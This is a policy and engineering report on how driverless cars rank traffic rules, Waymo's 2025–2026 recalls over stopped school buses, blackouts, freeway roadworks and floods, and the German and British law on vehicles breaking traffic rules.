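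Small changes in a rule's wording can alter the car's choice. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) expresses 19 driving rules as measures and tests alternative versions of some of them. One rule normally requires the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to do so changed the rulebook's ranking of two paths in 69 comparisons. The choice of measure also matters for clearance. If the rule measures only the closest approach, the car avoids a single very close pass, but if it adds up every shortfall in clearance, the car avoids a long series of slightly close ones.

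Some systems apply the law as a filter. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the relevant traffic rules and removes every manoeuvre that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. This planner would remove the only safe way past the broken-down lorry.

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead let the car break a rule and justify it afterwards. They write the Highway Code in a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into logic. In their simulations, devices such as speed cameras detect violations, and a separate program, acting as a police officer or judge, decides whether the car's reason excuses the violation. Penalty points make the car less likely to break rules in future. This approach doesn't need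 a complete list of exceptions, but the judgement comes too late to protect anyone from a bad decision.

### When the car is not sure what is there

The table for the lorry example assumes that the car knows the oncoming lane is empty. Most of the research makes similar assumptions. The Torc simulation gave the planner the true positions of the other road users, and Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensors can be trusted.

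Uncertainty is especially a problem for a strict ranking. Suppose the software estimates the chance of a collision at 1 in 100,000 if the car crosses the line and 1 in 200,000 if it waits. The car waits because that is slightly better on the top rule, and no threshold in a lower-ranked rule about delay can change that. Since nearly every movement carries some risk, the car might hardly move at all.

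The developers can avoid this by treating all collision risks below a certain level as equal, much as Halder and colleagues do with their intervals. But they then have to decide how much risk to people to accept in order to get past a lorry, which is the kind of trade-off the ranking seemed to avoid.

The lorry may also hide part of the oncoming lane. If the car treats hidden areas as occupied, as the Keio software does, it counts crossing into that lane as a likely collision and stays where it is. It might have to edge forward for a better view before it can cross.

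### Who sets the order?

In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planning software respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, one of them on the wrong side of the road. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the software steered the car into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, the software kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed.

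The second order protects the company from blame but results in a harder crash. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. They think human safety should come first and the order of everything else is open to discussion.

Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with people's preferences between pairs of paths in 92 driving scenarios. The ranking matched those preferences 80.9% of the time, which is close to the practical limit, because a typical individual agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. However, the data did not let them include progress, so the test does not show how long people think a car should wait before it crosses a solid line.

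Adjusting the order to suit each scenario raised agreement to 86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard order favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Changing the order by situation may therefore match human judgement better, but it is harder for a regulator to check. The 19 rules alone have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Chang and colleagues make the choice manageable by ranking seven groups of rules instead.

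### Cars that learn to drive from examples

In end-to-end driving, a single neural network, often trained on recordings of human drivers, turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Such a network may go around the lorry because people do, but it may also learn their bad habits. It contains no list of priorities for an engineer to inspect, and changing how it treats solid lines usually means retraining it.

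A rulebook can still help train or test such a network. *Competent Autonomous Driving* uses Highway Code rules to train models that turn images and language into driving actions. One of its checks is whether the chosen action begins the braking needed to yield to a pedestrian.

Chang and colleagues used their rulebook to search for failures in two simulated drivers, one programmed with rules and one trained by trial and error. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the trained driver broke at least one rule in 96.9% of runs and the programmed driver in 76.6%. In near-accident scenarios, also without pedestrians or cyclists, the trained driver's violations were less serious on average. The search looked for difficult conditions, so these figures don't estimate how often either driver would break rules on the road.

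Tests that reward imitation can be misleading. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that Torc's planner scored almost the same as the human drivers on safety and traffic rules, but 10.1 points lower on two rules that measured how closely it followed the recorded human's path. A car that crossed the line around a lorry safely, but ten seconds earlier than the human had, would lose marks in the same way.

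Sartor and Wyner propose a logic program that checks each action a learned system suggests before the car carries it out. The check makes the reasons for a decision visible, but it works only if the system can suggest an acceptable alternative. If the system's only suggestion is to cross the solid line and the check rejects it, the car stays stuck behind the lorry.

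## Waymo and stopped school buses

Software designed to get a stopped car moving again can also make it move when it should stay stopped. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals, sometimes after stopping first.

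### A feature for getting out of the way

On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles that ran its fifth-generation driving software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company blames a feature that keeps its cars from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature is useful if, say, a taxi is waiting in the space that a city bus needs to pull out. Around a school bus it could go wrong in three steps:

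- The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
- While the car was giving way, its software calculated that it might be holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle.
- The car drove on to clear the way, although the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The courtesy feature existed before the problem, which Waymo says appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. It changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo does not explain the change, but if the new method predicted that a school bus was about to pull away, for example, a taxi waiting in front of it would count as an obstacle. The prediction method and the courtesy feature could therefore produce a violation together even if each worked tolerably well alone.

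In a rulebook, this would be a ranking error, because the rule to keep out of the bus's way would rank above the rule to wait for the children. Waymo has not said that its software uses a rulebook, but its remedy was a similar change in priority, and the updated software no longer puts clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

Waymo also argues in the recall report that the danger was limited, because the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the buses, and no car hit anyone. But a bus can hide a child until she steps out from in front of it. A car travelling at 9 m/s (about 20 mph), with a half-second delay before braking at 6 m/s², needs about 11 metres to stop, so even with perfect sensors it would hit a child who stepped out 5 metres ahead.

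### Atlanta, then Austin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with no safety driver approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down the road past its entire left side. It passed near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

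Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and mid-November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The videos show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times. Crossing the line is a sensible way to get past a broken-down lorry, but a school bus will move off in a minute or so, so the car can wait.

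Austin had better evidence than most cities because its school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. On 5 November 2025 Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The recall report shows that Waymo only began installing the fix that day and did not finish until 17 November.

Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the cars in the five later violations may not have had the software update yet, in which case the problem was that Waymo gave its assurance too early, not that the software didn't work.

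The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service. It announced the recall on 5 December and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

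By then Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation, which the district reported on 1 December, two weeks after the last car got the update. The recall brought no new software because every affected car already had the update. Austin's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026 and 25 by March, and Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's had risen to nine.

### More than one cause

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the videos do not match Waymo's explanation that the cars stopped for the bus and then changed course to get out of its way, because many of them did not visibly stop or slow down. News reports support him. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* describes several cars that kept accelerating past buses as students got on and off. In a December video described in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly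 passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the car stopped briefly only after it had passed the bus.

The numbers also suggest a second cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, which leaves at least seven of the 19 violations on Austin's list. A few of those may have happened after 14 November, but any that did not must have had another cause if Waymo's count is right. Atlanta's count goes back to May, and software released in August could not have caused an incident in May.

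A possible second cause is that the cars sometimes failed to recognise the signals. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two of the company's cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. It would have had little need for such data if the software had reliably detected the flashing lights and only given them too low a priority. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the session (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

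### The remote assistant who answered "No"

In one of the later violations, the car acted correctly at first. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall, used video to reconstruct the violation in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

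At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. The weather was clear and dry. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's own side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

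Human drivers therefore committed five of the six violations, four of them while the Waymo was stopped. The software was the most careful driver on that street until a person advised it.

The NTSB has not said why the assistant got it wrong. The video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading. Overload is another known weakness of remote assistance, though nothing in the preliminary account suggests it here. The recall could not have prevented this violation, because the car was not trying to get out of anyone's way.

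The question was designed so that a single wrong answer could be dangerous. A wrong "No" sent the Waymo past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed it by a minute. The car should therefore need more evidence to leave than to stay. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree, or have the car wait as long as its own cameras showed anything like a flashing red light. The Clausthal parcel van has the same weakness, since it can stop safely without human help but can still depend on a human to restart safely.

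NHTSA had asked about this five weeks earlier, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. The agency asked what part remote assistance plays around school buses, what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed, and how Waymo designs changes to the assistants' interface.

### NHTSA asks whether the fix worked

NHTSA closed PE25013 in November 2026, nearly 13 months after opening it, and replaced it with RQ26006, a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA said it opened the query on 6 November because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

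That majority is surprising because the last counts reported for Austin and Atlanta total 34 incidents, of which at most a dozen or so can have happened after the update. NHTSA has probably found many more, either in other places or in Waymo's own records. But the period after the update was also much longer than the two months the faulty software was in use, so more incidents could still mean a lower rate. The remedy was incomplete, but it may have helped.

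Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is meaningful evidence for Austin, where every bus has a camera. Excluding the summer holiday, there were around 20 school weeks between March and the opening of the query. At the 1.5 violations a week that the district calculated in 2025, Waymo would have received about 30 citations in that time. The absence of citations is weaker evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras, and NHTSA has not published the date of the latest incident it knows of.

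### When should a company suspend service?

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He answers that if the cars can't handle stopped school buses, those buses are outside the cars' operational design domain, and the company should keep its cars away from them until it has shown that a fix works.

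This does not require a full halt. The district's proposed hours total more than eight a day and include both rush hours, but Koopman lists narrower options. School districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, so the cars could avoid those streets at those times. Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. The cars could also treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding, regardless of its lights, or Waymo could put safety drivers back in the cars that operate near school buses.

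Waymo defends continuing to operate by citing its overall record, which it says shows 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. If that figure is right, a suspension would move passengers into human-driven cars, which injure more people. A reader of Koopman's newsletter made the same point, asking whether many fewer deaths and injuries in total would justify a car that is worse in a few rare situations. Koopman replied that nobody will know the net effect for years and that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident in the meantime. His prediction about public opinion does not show that the public would be right.

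Waymo could have protected children at bus stops without suspending its whole service. Avoiding a few streets for a few minutes would have kept nearly all of the safety benefit it claims. Its refusal of the district's eight-hour ban is therefore defensible, but its apparent decision not to adopt a narrower restriction is not. By 30 October 2025, Waymo knew about the defect and had decided to install an urgent fix, yet its cars kept driving near school buses for the 18 days it took to update them all. The citation reported on 1 December was a second clear warning, because it came after the update that was supposed to end the problem.

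In a statement quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but it gave no figures to support this. By Koopman's rough calculation, Waymo's cars do worse than human drivers. Austin had about 200 Waymo cars and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he puts the rate for human drivers at about 1 in 100. This overstates the gap, because taxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as much as a typical private car. Per mile, the Waymos would then be about two or three times as bad as human drivers, instead of ten times. The fairest measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many encounters each car has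 had.

Penalties designed for people had little effect on Waymo. Each ticket in Austin cost $300, according to ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, so 25 of them come to $7,500, and Waymo paid each one on time. About 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first half of the school year did not get a second ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning", the assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026).

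Koopman suggests a points system for robotaxis like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend service or exclude the situation from its operating domain. He notes that a person with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence. It is harder to decide who counts as the driver of a robotaxi. If all the cars run the same software, 24 violations belong to one driver, but that driver also covers far more miles than any person. Measuring points per encounter with a stopped school bus would solve this, as long as someone other than the company counts the encounters.

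Austin had no power to impose such a rule, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. The state also had no passenger-service permit to withdraw, as California withdrew Cruise's. New state rules, due to take effect at the end of May 2026, require companies to certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law. A certificate signed in July 2025, when Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles, would not have addressed the software they received in September.

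## Waymo at dark traffic lights, police hand signals and closed lanes

A driverless car normally follows traffic lights and a stored map, but a power cut can turn off the lights, a police officer can overrule them by hand, and cones can close a lane that the map shows as open. The car then has to notice the change and work out what applies instead. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble in all three situations and on flooded roads.

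### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

However, a car at a dark signal sometimes sent a request to remote assistance to confirm it could go. Waymo had introduced this check early on as a precaution, and it had worked well enough in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers on already jammed streets. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a trade-press article, reports that hundreds of cars stalled, blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars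 to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

### How a queue of questions grows

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 assistants cover a city and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening 30 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants keep up. In a blackout the number doubles to 60, and the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. After an hour it takes 30 minutes.

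If λ requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer μ, the wait for a new request after t minutes is:

wait = (λ − μ)t / μ

As long as λ is larger than μ, the wait grows without limit. Assistants who worked 10% faster would slow the growth but not stop it.

In a real fleet, the queue eventually stops growing because cars waiting for an answer don't send new requests. Suppose the 60 requests a minute come from 600 cars that each ask once in every ten minutes of driving. If the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute, the queue levels off when 200 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped in the road for about five minutes at a time, because the 400 cars still driving send only 40 requests a minute.

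In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith notes that some of the stalled robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking others, so answering one car's request for help might be useless until another had moved. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies also sort and assign requests poorly when they have too many, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. For example, a company that answers requests in the order they arrive might help ten cars on side streets before the one blocking a main junction.

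### Safe for one car, harmful for a fleet

If one car waits ten seconds at a dark junction to have its decision checked, it delays the drivers behind it but might prevent a crash. The delay is worthwhile as long as few other cars need a check at the same time. In a blackout, some human drivers hesitate and others go. Waymo's cars run very similar software and met the same problem on the same afternoon and evening, so many of them waited at once. Backup sensors have the same weakness when fog blocks all of them.

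Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, according to the company's letter of 17 February 2026 to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Such a request does almost no harm if an assistant is free, but when requests are backed up, it delays the answer to a car that is stuck.

Smith thinks that stopping to wait for help may change the car's level of automation. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, it is a Level 4 system. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says Level 3 is arguably the better label. But Level 3 requires someone on board who can take over, and a Waymo has nobody to do that. Smith also points out that a power cut could take down the mobile networks, and the cars would then get no answers.

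Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and make fewer requests to assistants. Waymo could instead hire more assistants, but in the example it would need ten more, who would have little to do on most evenings. Reducing the requests is therefore the better remedy, although it removes a safety check. Waymo's account does not include how often an assistant told a car to wait at a dark signal, which would show how useful the check was.

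### What the Senate inquiry found

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. If a tenth of the fleet needed help at the same time, each assistant would have about four cars to help.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. His office, not a Senate committee, ran the inquiry and published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

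Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests is not material, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. That is a reasonable point about an ordinary day, but in a blackout the peak number of requests and how long the unresolved ones wait for an answer determine whether the streets stay clear. A regulator could ask for those two figures without asking for the total.

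The inquiry could not establish how heavily the cars rely on people because it had no figures on how often staff help them. There are too few staff to supervise every car constantly, but they could still help often. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or almost three for every car in the fleet.

The inquiry found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

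Markey's office also criticised differences in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. The companies' average one-way latency ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's was 150 for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no similar threshold for remote assistance, where the car keeps control. Staffing deserves more attention than latency, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds.

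Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, he doubts this because of the wrong answer that led a Waymo to drive past a school bus in Austin. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and said he is working on legislation, according to School Bus Fleet.

### An officer hidden by traffic

During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. An officer's signals override both the traffic lights and the four-way-stop rule, so a car has to recognise the officer, interpret the gesture and remember it.

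On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to such signals. It followed a crash in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filing, dates the crash to 8 May and gives the sequence:

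- An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped.
- Crossing traffic briefly hid the officer.
- The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward.
- It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

If this summary is right, the car made two mistakes. It acted as if the order to stop had lapsed once the officer was out of view, although such an order holds until the officer changes it. It also treated the space behind the obstruction as empty, whereas the Keio software would have assumed a vehicle was there.

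If the officer leaves while a lorry is blocking the view, a car that never discards the order would wait indefinitely. It could ask remote assistance whether the officer has gone, which is a sensible use of a person because the car is already stationary. But a power cut that puts officers at dozens of junctions would produce another surge of requests.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises harder cases, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light. A car that follows anyone's hand signals is easy to misuse, but one that requires proof of identity may ignore a real officer in plain clothes.

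Waymo finished installing its software remedy on 6 November, six months after the crash and about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Through the cones

Waymo opened its freeway (motorway) service in California in November 2025. By May 2026 its cars had driven into roadworks at least 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

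Elliot Slade, a passenger on one ride through roadworks in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police then chased it.

In its recall report, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles the ranking error around school buses. For example, a car might swerve through a gap in the cones to avoid a slow lorry, which is the right choice only if the lane beyond the cones is open.

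The incidents came in clusters, as the hesitation during the blackout had. Cars running identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones several times before anyone at the company steps in.

Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May incidents and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

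The problem came back within months. AutoSpies reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three happened three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive to reduce this risk, according to Clubic's French report *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* Waymo says none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

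Koopman, in an interview with The Verge quoted by Clubic, blames a move to end-to-end driving, in which the software learns to drive from examples. He thinks this software mishandles details such as a gap between two cones because it has trouble with familiar objects in unusual settings. His explanation fits the May incidents, but it comes from outside Waymo. Waymo's report on the June recall doesn't mention the training method.

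### California's freeway ban

The California DMV acted after two incidents in early November. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

In a traffic break, Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that a crew ahead can clear debris or a crash. Passing the police is dangerous because the crew ahead believes no traffic is coming. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. There may be no cone or sign for the software to detect, and a map can't show a closure that moves with the police. Hogan had never heard of a traffic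 break before he encountered one, but he knew to stay behind the police.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Its service on ordinary streets continues.

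A confused self-driving car can usually stop and ask for help on a city street. This is harder on a freeway, even though freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said that the delay in getting remote help becomes a big issue at 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels more than 150 metres during a five-second wait. It covers about 9 of those metres while the signal travels to an American centre and back, and the rest while a person looks and responds. The car therefore has to handle roadworks correctly by itself, or slow down early enough to make time for help.

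### Slowing down for deep water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The sensors worked, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down makes sense if the sensors can gather more useful information as the car gets closer, as they would with an unidentified object in the road. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water but reveal little about its depth, so the car's estimate of the depth may be no better at the edge than it was 50 metres back. If the car still can't rule out deep water at the edge, it has to stop or turn round.

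Waymo restricted its operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. But Waymo still paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. The restrictions did not keep the cars out of all floods, though some of those streets may have had lower speed limits than the roads the recall covered.

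### Comparing the remedies

| Problem | Software change | Narrower domain | More human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signals | Information about power cuts | Service paused during the blackout | Better emergency procedures promised |
| Flooded roads | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 | Weather and map restrictions from 20 April | None announced |
| Officers' hand signals | Completed 6 November 2026 | None announced | None announced |
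| Closed lanes, June recall | Completed 29 June 2026 | Freeway driving suspended until 25 June | More scope to assist cars inside a construction zone |
| Closed lanes, November recall | Still in development on 20 November | No driverless freeway rides anywhere in the US | None announced |

Restricting where the cars can drive is the fastest remedy, and it works best where the boundary is clear. Anyone can check whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway, but a rule to avoid roads that might flood depends on the forecast, and a rule to avoid closed lanes depends on somebody having recorded the closure. This may be why the adjustment of 6 November failed within three days. Staying off freeways altogether removes the risk, but it makes trips longer and possibly more expensive for passengers.

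A software change can fix the cause without those drawbacks, but it is much harder to verify. Waymo's cars had 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, so the June update was inadequate. It is unclear whether the update helped, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, and it expanded its California service area in August. A month without a reported crash is too short to prove much about the hand-signal update.

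More human help is the weakest remedy for these problems. An assistant can guide a car out of a construction zone, but only after the car has entered the zone or stopped. During the blackout, the cars needed more help than the assistants could give.

Waymo should therefore restrict its cars first and lift the restriction only when it has evidence that the new software works. In June the company decided for itself when to return to freeways, nine days after it began installing the update. This time, before returning to California's freeways, it has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Its cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo has not announced a date for their return or a final remedy for the flood recall.

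## What the law allows when a car must break a traffic rule

An ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a driverless taxi on a two-way street. Queuing cars fill the oncoming lane. On the kerb side, a solid line marks off an empty cycle lane. The cycle lane is too narrow for the ambulance, but the taxi could move into it and let the ambulance through the middle of the road. A human driver would probably check for cyclists, cross the line slowly and move back afterwards.

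Whether the taxi may do the same depends on where it is. In Germany it generally has to stop and ask a person before it breaks a traffic rule. In California its software may break the rule if safety requires it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard and leaves the details to later documents.

### Germany: stop and ask

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021 because no harmonised international rules existed, according to the draft law published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. The law lets these vehicles operate in areas that the authorities have approved. An ordinance with more detailed requirements has applied since 1 July 2022, according to Verkehrslexikon (2022).

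Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to obey traffic law by itself. If it could continue its trip only by breaking that law, it must enter a minimal risk condition, suggest manoeuvres to a technical supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve one.

The technical supervisor is a person who can be far away and need not watch the vehicle constantly. Under section 1f, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle still does the driving, so this is remote assistance. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out. That rule might have stopped the Waymo in Austin whose remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus, but only if the car's software had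 recognised the danger.

The procedure suits a car that is stuck behind a broken-down lorry and can wait for approval. It suits the ambulance much less well, because a taxi waiting for approval keeps blocking its way. If the request and answer take 20 seconds, the ambulance is delayed by that long. In a surge of requests like the one during the San Francisco blackout, the delay could be minutes.

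Separate German traffic regulations order all other road users to make way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren. If crossing the line counts as obeying that order, the taxi breaks no law and doesn't need approval. Section 1e does not settle which duty comes first, so the developer has to decide when writing the software.

### What Britain asked, and what people answered

In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public directly about rule-breaking by automated cars. Carmakers, lawyers, insurers, safety groups and individuals sent 178 responses. The Commissions' 2019 analysis, *Automated vehicles*, gives these results:

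| Should the car ever be able to... | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 expressly in favour (56%) |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 expressly in favour (52%) |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 124 | 46 in favour (37%) |
| Exceed the speed limit within the margin police tolerate? | 123 | About 60 said never, and a similar number disagreed |
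| Edge through pedestrians, at some risk of injuring them? | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. The arguments are more useful.

Most people who supported letting automated cars mount the pavement thought the cars should have the same options as human drivers. The road safety charity Brake said an automated car should never move suddenly onto a pavement, but it accepted slow manoeuvres for emergency vehicles if the company had shown they were safe. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, argued that swerving is very rarely the best response on a 30 mph street and that sensors may not detect someone coming out of a building. These objections are strong against swerving at speed, but weak against creeping onto an empty pavement for an ambulance, because the car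 then has time to check for people.

The dispute over speeding concerned a margin of 10% plus 2 mph, which comes to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road safety group, pointed out that police use the margin because their equipment is imperfect and they want to concentrate on serious offences, and that it does not give anyone permission to speed. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that manufacturers would compete to use the whole margin, so 35 mph would become the new limit. A car has 36% more kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 30 mph.

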